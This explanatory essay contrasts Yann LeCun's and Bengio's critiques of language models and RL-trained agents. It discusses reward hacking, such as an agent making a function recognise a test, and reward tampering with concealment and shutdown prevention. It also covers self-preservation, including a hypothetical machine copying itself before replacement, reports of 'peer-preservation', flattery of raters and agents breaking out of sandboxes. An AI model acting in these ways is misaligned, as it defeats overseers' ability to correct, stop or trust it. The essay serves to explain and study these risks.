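# What LeCun's and Bengio's critiques of language models are aimed at

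## From next-token predictor to trained agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that are set by training it on an enormous body of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs, and so are the software agents that now carry out long tasks for their users. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to make neural networks practical, think this is the wrong approach. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). Wan (2019), in *Hinton, LeCun & Bengio Named 2018 ACM Turing Award Laureates*, lists among Bengio's contributions the probabilistic modelling of sequences, word embeddings (words represented as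 lists of numbers) and attention, all of which went into the language models he now criticises.

LeCun ran AI research at Meta for twelve years, then left to found AMI Labs. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers LLMs useful but denies that they lead to real intelligence. He isn't afraid of them either. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the year's incidents of AI agents misbehaving, including the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computers that should have contained the agents. Bengio, responding to the same summer's events, told a news agency that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua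 Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) wrote that the incidents were a preview of that loss of control.

Roughly, LeCun objects that predicting the next piece of text gives a system no way to foresee the effects of its actions. Bengio objects that imitating people and then training on reward gives a system goals nobody chose. The two men do disagree, but some of the difference between their positions comes from the term "LLM", which covers at least four different things.

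### Four things called an LLM

1. A network architecture, usually the transformer: a particular stack of layers in which each position in a text draws information from other positions through attention.
2. A way of producing output, autoregressive generation: one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens already produced.
3. A training objective, next-token prediction: adjusting the network so that it assigns high probability to each next token of existing text, given the text before it.
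4. A finished product: the system a customer uses, which its developer has trained further on reward and often supplied with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

Engineers mix these freely. Google's BERT is a transformer, but it doesn't generate text autoregressively; Google trained it to restore text that researchers had deliberately corrupted. The chipmaker Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) replaces part of the transformer's attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward, but Nvidia pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens of text much as it would have trained any other language model. The difference between objective and product is easier to miss, because both usually go by one name. Nvidia releases a pretrained and a post-trained version of Nemotron 3 Super, and *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, uses "K2" for both the pretrained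 network and the one produced by reinforcement learning.

A criticism of one item on the list can therefore leave the others untouched. For example, an objection to how much memory transformers use is not an objection to next-token prediction. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposes changing the training objective and the way the data is processed, while keeping most of the existing tools, including network architectures. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun criticises the "pure LLM", and says that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, this particular argument may not apply to many products sold as LLMs.

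### Predicting text

The objective has a short mathematical statement, which Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, set out in the standard form. Take a text of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and a network with parameters $\theta$. By the chain rule of probability, the network's probability for the whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

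where $y_{<t}$ means every token before $y_t$. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as an opening, "test" 0.02 after "The", and "failed" 0.3 after "The test", then it gives the three-word text a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.0006. The chain rule is an identity. It holds for any distribution over texts, so writing the probability this way rules out no text and no pattern among texts. What can go wrong is the network's estimate of each factor.

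The loss on a single text is minus the logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Training means adjusting $\theta$ to make the total loss over all the training texts small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_T) = -\log p_\theta(y_1) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid y_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_T \mid y_{<T}).$$

For the three-word example, the loss is about 7.4 (using natural logarithms), and more than half of it comes from the surprising word "test". The loss falls only when the model puts more probability on what the writer wrote next, whether or not it is true or useful.

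During training, the preceding tokens $y_{<t}$ always come from the true text. If the model's best guess after "The" is "cat" but the document says "The test", the next step still proceeds from "The test". This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps errors from accumulating during training and lets the hardware process every position of a text at once. In use, there is no true text, so the model picks a token, appends it, and conditions the next choice on its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the worry is that one early error leads to contexts that training never covered.

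Thankaraj and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a toy puzzle from earlier work. The model receives a description of a star-shaped network of points, with a starting point at the hub and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path between them. The only hard step is choosing the arm. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct first step when it predicts the second, so it can learn to follow an arm outwards without learning how to choose one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction were right 50% of the time with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with twenty, the same as random guessing. The researchers then inserted a snippet of the later path into the training texts, before the hard choice. With the same architecture and essentially the same loss, accuracy rose to 100% in all three cases. (With two arms and a longer path, it reached at most 91% without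 outside hints.) This is only a toy puzzle, but it shows how easily one could blame the transformer, or token-by-token generation itself, for a failure that a change to the training sequences was enough to remove.

A network trained only in this way is a base language model. It is one kind of pure predictor, a model trained only to predict data, with no reward for the effects of its outputs.

### The stages of a current model

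Hardly anyone outside research uses a base model directly. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two stages in training current systems. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate what people write. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), trial-and-error training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Bengio divides RL into three kinds: training to reason on problems with checkable answers, to act in the outside world with tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of.

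Developers discovered these uses in a different order. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) starts with human approval, which OpenAI used to make models follow instructions. OpenAI then released this work to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022. Training for reasoning followed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, and training for action came after that. By mid-2026, developers were evaluating their flagship models mainly on long tasks done with tools.

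The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe a whole pipeline of this kind in *GLM-5* (2026). Pretraining used about 27 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and science. A shorter "mid-training" phase of about 1.5 trillion tokens then raised the length of text the model can handle to 200,000 tokens and added material on software engineering. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still learned by imitation, but from selected examples of good conversation, reasoning and tool use. The team left mistakes in the example transcripts but excluded them from the loss, so that the model would learn how to recover from mistakes without being trained to make them.

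The next three stages train the model with rewards. In the reasoning stage, the model attempts problems in mathematics, science and code, and an automatic judge marks each attempt right or wrong. In the agentic stage, it works on software and search tasks that take many steps. A general stage then aims for answers that are accurate, sympathetic and natural in style, with rewards from a mix of fixed rules, trained scoring models and language models acting as judges. The team warns that trained scoring models are prone to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Because each stage tends to erode the skills learned in the one before, a last round of training brings the model closer to its own earlier versions.

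During RL, the model learns from text it generated itself, which largely closes the gap between training and use that teacher forcing leaves open. The loss previously measured agreement with a document, but minimizing it now raises the probability of attempts that scored better than others at the same problem, whether or not a person would have written them.

The boundary between the two stages is not sharp. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports that mid-training had begun to teach tool use before post-training started, and the GLM-5 team increased the share of synthetic agent transcripts late in mid-training. A 2026 base model may therefore have trained on records of machines pursuing tasks as well as on human prose. It is still a pure predictor by the definition above, because nobody rewarded it for results. But the machines in those records had probably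 been through RL, and if so, the base model learned to imitate behavior that was shaped by reward.

### One request, three systems

Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers fails a test because it divides by zero when the list is empty. A user types the name of the test and asks for a fix.

Given a bug report, a base model continues the document. It could plausibly continue with a corrected function, a second user's complaint about the same bug, or a maintainer's request for the version number, because all of these follow bug reports on the web. The prompt's layout strongly affects which continuation is likely. GLM-5's mid-training data, for example, included about 10 million bug reports and feature requests paired with the code changes that answered them, so a prompt in that format would make a patch much more likely. Whatever the continuation, the model only produces text and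 doesn't run any code, and its training loss had no term for whether the test passes.

A chat model answers the user because fine-tuning and approval training have made helpful replies far more probable than other continuations. The user gets an explanation and a corrected function, but still has to paste in the code and run the test. If the fix is wrong, the model receives no sign of it unless the user reports it, and a confident explanation of a wrong fix may please a rater who doesn't check.

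In an agent, a surrounding program passes the model's output to real tools and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. For example, the model outputs a command to run a test, receives an error message, and then outputs commands to open the file, edit it and run the test again. If the edit breaks something else, the cycle repeats. To train for this, the GLM-5 team used real reports to build more than 10,000 working software environments across nine programming languages. Each environment has some tests that fail before a correct change and pass after it, and others that must pass both before and after. Episodes can be very long. *Kimi K3* (2026), a paper on a leading open-weight model, describes agentic RL over a million tokens, with the state of the sandbox preserved along the way.

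All three systems generate autoregressively and could share an architecture. Only the agent has been trained in a way that used the results of its outputs to change its parameters. With this kind of training, a program can pass the test without being repaired. An edit that makes the function recognise the test and return the expected number could earn the same reward as a real repair, unless the environment's designers check for it.

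### Policy, agent, goal, world model

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token or, on a coarser view, the next whole command. The function $p_\theta$ from the formulas above is already such a rule, and the GLM-5 team renames it $\pi_\theta$, the usual symbol for a policy, when RL begins. Even a base model becomes a policy once somebody connects its outputs to tools. Before RL, the model's probabilities estimate what a writer would put next. RL then adjusts them according to which actions were rewarded.

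An agent is a system that takes many steps towards a result, each depending on how the earlier ones turned out. Below, "RL-trained agent" means a language model that has been further trained on reward and is used as an agent, usually with tools.

Goal-directed behaviour is harder to identify. One workable test is to block the system's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another. If the usual command for running a program's tests is missing, and the system installs the package or finds another command, then its goal predicts its behaviour better than any list of its habits. Systems can be goal-directed to different degrees, and calling one goal-directed does not imply that it has experiences. Bengio gives the same caution about his own use of "seek" and "try", which he offers as shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight.

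A world model, in LeCun's usage, takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. For the failing test, it would predict what the test run will print if a given edit is made. A policy chooses the edit but does not necessarily predict its result. A chess player who has memorised an opening has a good policy for the first ten moves but may have no idea what happens if the opponent deviates from it. The distinction applies directly to GLM-5, whose agentic training computed the loss only on the tokens the model produced and excluded the environment's replies. Any ability the model has to predict those replies must come from earlier training stages or be a by-product of learning which commands work.

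## LeCun's case against token prediction

LeCun makes at least four arguments against LLMs, and a system could avoid some of them while still being subject to the rest. He usually presents several together. In a typical lecture he moves from error rates to house cats to the optic nerve within a few slides, so it is easy to mistake the arguments for one big objection.

### Compounding error

The best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic that LeCun posted online in 2023. (A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, roughly "Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong", preserves the posts.) Picture all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token. Some branches lead to good answers, and most don't. Let $e$ be the probability that the next token takes the model off the good branches. If $e$ is the same at every position, if errors are independent of one another, and if the model can never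 get back, then an answer of $n$ tokens is good with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

Suppose the model makes an error once in a thousand tokens on average, so that $e = 0.001$. A 100-token answer is then good about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer 0.005% of the time. If better training makes $e$ ten times smaller, answers can be about ten times longer at the same reliability, so a 10,000-token answer would be good 37% of the time. For an even chance of completing one of Kimi K3's million-token episodes without an error, $e$ would have to be about 7 in ten million. LeCun granted in the posts that training can reduce $e$, but denied that it can eliminate the problem. He said that a solution would require models that keep their fluency without being autoregressive.

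In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". He wrote on the same slide that they cannot be made factual or non-toxic and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula is correct if its assumptions are, but critics dispute them, for example in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026). LeCun has acknowledged at least one of the assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that he called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The Harvard slide didn't mention this assumption. By September 2025, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, had added the words "assuming independence of errors" above the formula but kept the word "doomed".

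### Text carries too little

In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a large language model. In his calculation, the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has some 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, which comes to $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes of vision. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day.

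The child's lead over the LLM is now narrow, and it used to be much larger. On the 2024 Harvard slides, the child had seen "50 times more data". The training corpus in the comparison has since grown about 4.5-fold, but the lead shrank more because LeCun lowered his estimate for each fibre, which used to be ten bytes per second. Another revision of that size would put the LLM far ahead. In *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview by an investor in his company, LeCun calls the two quantities roughly the same order of magnitude. He still used the comparison in Paris that year, according to The Next Web, but it no longer shows that text is short on bytes. It can still support a claim about the kind of information that text contains.

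The podcaster Lex Fridman challenged LeCun on this point in 2024, saying that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more information than a byte of vision, perhaps enough to build a model of the physical world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun replies that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine. People can picture a water bottle turned by 90 degrees, or plan to build something out of wood, without using words. He thinks that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though he allows that a simulated one might do. As evidence, he cites Moravec's paradox, which holds that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table without any training, but systems that pass the bar exam can do neither.

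LeCun says that he and his colleagues tried for about ten years to train the same kind of model on video and failed. A text predictor can handle uncertainty because it has a finite vocabulary and can give every token in it a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans around a room, a model might predict that a wall will come into view, but it has no way to predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. LeCun argues that training it to predict such details forces it to model noise. His own design, JEPA, is meant to predict an abstract description of the scene instead.

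LeCun's complaint here is about the training objective and the data. "The architecture is good," he told Fridman about the networks his group had used for images. Those networks learned poor features when trained to restore damaged pictures, but good ones when trained on labelled pictures.

### No search

LeCun thinks of reasoning as search. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that an intelligent machine needs one component that proposes solutions and another that evaluates them. A chess program of this sort uses a network to score the possible moves and follows only the promising ones, which keeps the tree of possibilities from growing too large. A pure LLM has no such procedure. It produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, so every token gets the same amount of computation whether the question is trivial or very hard. *What does Yann LeCun think about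 AGI* also records this point from one of his 2025 talks.

Recent chatbots write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and they write a longer one for a harder problem. LeCun calls this "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" to approach reasoning. By his reasoning, a model comparing five routes to Paris has to spell out all five in words, and every word is another chance to go wrong. A person planning the trip starts with something like "get to the airport" and leaves the taxi for later. LeCun accepts that generating many answers and using a second network to pick the best is search, but he calls it "a very primitive form" because it searches strings of tokens instead of abstract representations.

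At a workshop in Montreal in February 2026, Alessandro Lazaric, arguing the case for reinforcement learning, asked LeCun what search provides that a well-trained policy lacks, and why a policy should generalise worse than a world model when both learn from data. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), LeCun answered that a function giving the right action in every situation takes exponentially more bits to write down than a model of how the situation works. Bengio, who was on the same panel, agreed. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, while a table of the best move in every position would be far too large to write down. A program with the rules and a search procedure can handle positions it was never trained on.

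Lazaric answered that a policy can take the goal as one of its inputs, and then it generalises too. LeCun pointed to robotics companies, which need enormous numbers of demonstrations for each task and still get brittle behaviour. I don't think that settles it, because the counting argument applies to a perfect policy, and a useful agent only has to be good enough in the situations it meets.

### No prediction of consequences

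Agents have become the industry's main product, and in 2026 LeCun has repeatedly criticized them for being unable to predict the outcome of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agentic systems can do this. He called that a very bad way to produce an action and said "it might be dangerous".

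In his slides for the lecture, LeCun borrows two terms from psychology, System 1 for fast, automatic responses and System 2 for deliberate thought. A System 1 agent maps the present state directly to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". LeCun puts agents built on LLMs in this category. A System 2 agent uses a world model to predict where each possible action would lead, then searches for actions that accomplish the task.

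Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. People in the training data often deleted old backup folders, so the agent's policy gives a high probability to a command that deletes one. This time the folder holds the only copy of the user's photographs. A planner with a decent world model would predict that deleting the folder leaves no copy, and would reject the plan if its designers had penalized data loss. The System 1 agent avoids the mistake only if something in the text so far makes the command less likely.

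LeCun isn't consistent about how completely LLMs fail to predict the consequences of their actions. His statement that "almost none of those systems at the moment" can do this is an empirical claim that better agents could make obsolete. In *AI for the Real World*, he says that LLMs are "completely incapable" of it, and that he doesn't understand how anyone could think of building agents without this ability.

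He also argued in Montreal that some prompt will always get around the fine-tuning developers use to make LLMs behave. A planner could instead check each plan against fixed constraints before acting. According to the description of Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026), a podcast episode from May, he calls LLMs "intrinsically unsafe". He worries mostly about an agent that does damage because it failed to predict it, while Bengio worries more about one that predicts the damage correctly and goes ahead. But LeCun came close to Bengio's concern in one line of the Harvard slides, where he listed "behaving properly" among the things LLMs are bad at because "they mimic behaviors from the training set".

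### Which "LLM" each argument attacks

| Argument | Target | Effect of changing only the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Autoregressive generation | The argument survives, though $e$ may fall |
| Text carries too little | Next-token prediction on text; for video, any objective that requires every detail | The point about text survives; the point about video may not |
| No search | Autoregressive generation, plus the network's fixed depth | The argument survives until someone adds a search procedure |
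| No prediction of consequences | The finished product, when it acts as an agent | The argument fails if the new objective teaches the model to predict the results of its actions |

Surprisingly little of LeCun's case against token prediction depends on the next-token objective. Two of the arguments concern how a system produces its output and would apply equally to a network that had learned its probabilities in a different way. Reinforcement learning changes the objective but doesn't by itself make the change called for in the last row. GLM-5's agentic training, for instance, left the environment's replies out of the loss.

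LeCun criticizes the transformer only lightly. He did complain in Montreal that attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, because the model compares every position with every other instead of building up a more abstract summary. But none of the four arguments depends on this complaint.

### Reinforcement learning and the "pure" LLM

LeCun's remarks about models trained with RL are mostly dismissive. On the December 2025 podcast episode *EP20* of The Information Bottleneck, he said the industry's plan for reaching superintelligence is to scale up LLMs, add synthetic data, hire thousands of people to teach the system in post-training, and "invent new tweaks on RL". He called this "complete bullshit" and said it would never work.

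Part of his reason is that RL needs "insane amounts of trials", as he put it on his slides in both 2024 and 2025. A program that learns a game by RL has to play to the end before it finds out whether its moves were any good, and then has to work backwards to determine which moves led to the result. He describes the version used for LLMs as similar but simpler. He makes a related complaint about fine-tuning on answers written by experts. Developers can cover the common questions, but there is always a long tail of others, where a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

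LeCun advised researchers to "Abandon Reinforcement Learning" in 2024 and again in 2026. He would replace it with model-predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller predicts the results of several possible action sequences and chooses the best. He would still use reinforcement learning, but only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic, the component that estimates future costs.

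It is harder to say whether LeCun thinks today's products are LLMs at all. In a January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that the latest chatbots are no longer pure LLMs. They combine an LLM with many other things, such as perception systems and code that solves particular problems, and the LLM acts as a kind of orchestrator. He had given Manyika a different reason, which was that they use a second network to choose among candidate answers.

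In both versions, a system stops being a pure LLM when engineers add a component to it. Neither remark mentions reinforcement learning, so a model that has been through months of it and then answers with one long chain of thought would seem to count as pure, and all four arguments would apply to it. Adding components doesn't by itself exempt a product from his criticism either. LeCun said in the same magazine interview that an agent without a world model will inevitably make mistakes, whatever else it contains.

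### Code and mathematics

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful. He told MIT Technology Review that in one sense they haven't been overhyped, because they help so many people who write, do research or program. His concessions about reasoning are more recent. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for, along with using tools such as search engines and calculators. Two years later, he opened his Brown slides by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet can't clear the dinner table.

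He explains the change by treating code and mathematics as special. He says in *AI for the Real World* that manipulating symbols in these two domains is "actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". He made the same exception in Montreal, where he said that a mathematician who writes symbols on a page gets results nobody had thought of beforehand, so reasoning in the language itself is legitimate. He maintains that LLMs are "just never going to get there" for everyday tasks that require common sense and planning.

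But his conversation with Manyika suggests another explanation. He says a pure LLM lacks a component that checks its outputs, and programs and proofs are also outputs that a computer can run and check. LeCun assumes in his forecasts that success depends on symbols, in which case it should stop at the edge of formal subjects. If it depends on checking instead, it should spread to any task for which someone can build a reliable automatic judge, including much work with software tools.

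### From 2022 to 2026

Most of the case predates ChatGPT. In his position paper *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), LeCun asked how machines could learn about the world largely by observation, reason and plan in ways compatible with the usual training methods, and represent plans at several levels of abstraction. In a summary with the same title, Wollowski (2024) quotes the paper's aim of machines whose behaviour is "driven by intrinsic objectives" instead of external supervision or rewards. LeCun's distrust of reward therefore didn't begin as a reaction to RL-trained language models.

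LeCun presented the compounding-error formula the following year. In May 2023, according to the *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he also predicted that autoregressive LLMs would have a very short shelf life. He listed code generation among their uses and expected software engineering to be revolutionised. His forecast about software engineering has been more accurate than the one about shelf life, since K2 and GLM-5, both released later, are autoregressive.

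The formula doesn't appear on LeCun's 2026 Brown slides, but he hasn't publicly retracted it. In the same slides, he describes his own planner as applying its world model "auto-regressively in representation space", so that each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Errors can build up there too. To address this, LeCun proposes making detailed predictions only over short periods and using more abstract ones for the distant future. His objection must therefore be to chaining predictions token by token, rather than to chained prediction in general.

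In place of the formula, the Brown slides feature an early and prominent contrast between agents that react and agents that plan. The world model has been central to LeCun's programme since 2022, but he now uses it to criticise products already on sale. He still makes forecasts, and on the May podcast he predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027. He was more cautious about his own approach at Brown, where he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

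## Bengio's case against goals nobody chose

LeCun expects better prediction to make AI agents safer. Bengio thinks better prediction makes an agent with the wrong goals more dangerous, so he starts by asking where the goals come from. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, attributes the danger to systems trained to imitate people (pretraining) and to optimise for outcomes (reinforcement learning). When an 80,000 Hours interviewer said he would worry mostly about the training that turns models into agents, Bengio answered, "I'm worried about both."

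### Goals from reward

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe RL as a search for a policy that collects the most reward. After training, the rewards stop, but the policy goes on acting as if they were still coming. A model can therefore end up with reward-derived goals, meaning goal-directed behaviour it acquired because training rewarded the results. Its designers may not have intended these goals.

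Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing. A list of everything people would object to would be exponentially long, so any reward engineers can write down leaves some objections out. An AI rewarded for reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases could get a perfect score by killing everything that can fall ill. This is an extreme form of reward hacking. Companies do something milder when they pay lawyers to find legal ways of avoiding tax.

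Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. In one video game experiment, researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

The most speculative part of the argument concerns reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of its own reward, like a trained bear that grows strong enough to take the fish it used to earn by doing tricks. An AI's reward is a number stored in a computer. An agent that understood its own training well enough could work out that all its past successes had put a high number in that location. Writing the number directly would then be a better way to get reward than doing the work. People would stop this if they noticed, so the best plan would also include hiding the tampering and preventing anyone from switching the agent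 off. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under mild assumptions, such tampering is the optimal policy. But the result describes an ideal maximiser of long-term reward. RL only pushes a network towards behaviour that scored well, and the network may never come to pursue reward itself.

The argument for instrumental goals needs fewer assumptions. An instrumental goal is something worth pursuing as a step towards almost any other goal. For example, an agent whose job is to keep a website running all year will fail if someone shuts it down in March. Staying in operation therefore helps it do its job, as do having spare computers and controlling the passwords. A designer doesn't have to include any of these goals in the reward for the agent to pursue them.

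More capable systems make all of these problems worse. Bengio and his co-authors use the (probably apocryphal) story of a nail factory that made a vast number of tiny, useless nails when planners set its quota by number, and a few enormous ones when they set it by weight instead. Mild pressure on a rough measure usually improves what people care about, but strong pressure eventually harms it. In his September 2026 essay, Bengio applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a larger model, trained for longer, is better at finding actions that achieve its goals. He suggests predicting how more capable agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

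Bengio's criticism also covers training on human approval. Pleasing raters is a vague goal, and flattery often scores better than the truth. A model may also earn approval for behaviour that raters would have rejected had they understood it.

### Goals from imitation

None of this applies to a pure predictor. Bengio's argument about pretraining starts from the fact that people wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals. A model that reproduces the patterns in their writing can acquire imitation-derived goals, meaning goal-directed behaviour learned from that writing.

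The 2025 paper describes how this might work. A prompt makes some kinds of writer more likely than others, and the model's continuation reflects what the likely kind of writer would want, even if the prompt never mentioned a goal. Suppose a prompt describes an office computer that learns its owners will replace it on Monday. People have written many stories like this in which the machine pleads, stalls or copies itself elsewhere, so a good text predictor gives such continuations a substantial probability. If the model has access to a command line, the continuation may be a command that copies files.

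Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained to imitate people could become more capable than a person, because it imitates almost everybody who has ever written anything rather than one individual. It can also use fast search tools and run as many copies that exchange information far faster than people can talk.

Asking the model to be truthful doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the prompt includes the instruction "only make true statements". Some people in the training data who received such an instruction lied afterwards, and others were mistaken. A perfectly calibrated text predictor would reproduce their false statements as often as people make them in that context. Its probabilities would accurately reflect what people write, but its text could still mislead anyone who took it as testimony about the world.

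As evidence that pretraining matters, Bengio told 80,000 Hours about reports of "peer-preservation", in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He found this hard to explain by reward, since it isn't clear what the model gains, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because an agent that benefits from another's help has a reason to keep it running. Bengio himself wrote in September that collaboration follows from reward-seeking whenever several agents have overlapping goals. The essay treats self-preservation as an instrumental goal that imitation may reinforce, which seems a safer position. Separating the effects of imitation and reward requires experiments that change one stage of training and leave the other alone.

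Bengio told the interviewer that nobody, himself included, can be sure today's methods will fail, but that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable to him.

### The training signal

About three years before the interview, Bengio showed a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." More narrowly, he objects to training a system to achieve a goal in the world, even if that goal were accurate prediction.

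AI safety researchers have long discussed oracles, systems that only answer questions. If a developer trained an oracle by rewarding the accuracy of all its future forecasts, a system that planned ahead could raise its total score by giving a false answer now that led people to buy it more computing power. It could also make the world easier to predict, in Bengio's extreme example by getting humans to kill one another. The problem arises because the training signal depends on events that the predictions can influence.

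Bengio instead wants a signal that measures how well a system explains existing data. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses the laws of physics as his example. A very good simulator of those laws would predict what happens to people without preferring one outcome to another.

Bengio's proposed system, the Scientist AI, can use transformers or "whatever works best", so he expects it to benefit from other people's work on memory and on learning continually from new information. He also says its training is closer to pretraining than to RL. But he wants to train a new network from scratch. Developers could instead fine-tune an existing model with the new objective, which would be much cheaper and might work well enough, but his mathematical guarantees wouldn't cover the result.

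### "Someone said x"

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the proposal. The Predictor is the part of the Scientist AI that learns from data. It estimates the probability that a statement $y$ is true given a context $x$. Unlike a language model, which divides probability among wordings such as "it rained" and "there was rain", the Predictor assigns a probability to the event that both sentences describe.

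Before training, software rewrites the data so that every record is true. Most sentences become communication acts, which record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a website says that a berry cures headaches, the software records that the website made this claim. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement once the record includes who said it. The software reserves a separate factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. When in doubt, it records a communication act. The paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but gives no finished algorithm.

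Hypotheses also take the factual form. When the Predictor has to explain why the website made its claim, one candidate explanation must be that the berry really does cure headaches. Others might be that the site sells berries or that its author misread a study. A component called the Explainer proposes these candidates, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The network therefore has to assign a probability to the underlying claim even when nobody has supplied the right answer.

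Training aims at a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior and updating it on all the evidence:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is the prior, a probability distribution over possible causal models of the world, which could favour those with shorter descriptions. Computing $P_n$ exactly is infeasible, so a network $Q$ approximates it. The training loss $J(Q)$ must be zero when $Q$ agrees with $P_n$ on every query and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest. They mean that its answers, which can still be wrong, depend on the prior, the model class and the data, and never on their own consequences.

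The system needs some verified facts, mainly to learn what the factual form means. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that checked proofs and program outputs would supply plenty of them, and that engineers could classify whole databases at once instead of judging each statement. The network must then extend the factual form to psychology or politics, where almost all the evidence is what people say. If this fails, he expects the Predictor to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would at least be cautious.

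A worse failure would be for the Predictor to give confident answers to a question slightly different from the one in the text. This could happen if the meaning of the hypotheses drifted, a risk Bengio raised when someone asked after his 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hardest. The 2026 paper argues that a drifted meaning would explain the data less economically, because it would have to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions all at once. The paper presents this reason for optimism as a premise for engineers to test.

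### A flat Earth

The paper gives the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which tries to account for gravity without a globe by claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training record includes only the fact that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025.

Some invented numbers illustrate the update. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that the Earth is a flat disc accelerating upward and $R$ the hypothesis that it is a rotating globe. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.5, which is too high for $F$. If the Earth were flat, the probability that some society would say so might be 0.99. If it is round, the probability might still be 0.9, because people often form groups around false beliefs. The claim therefore barely favours $F$.

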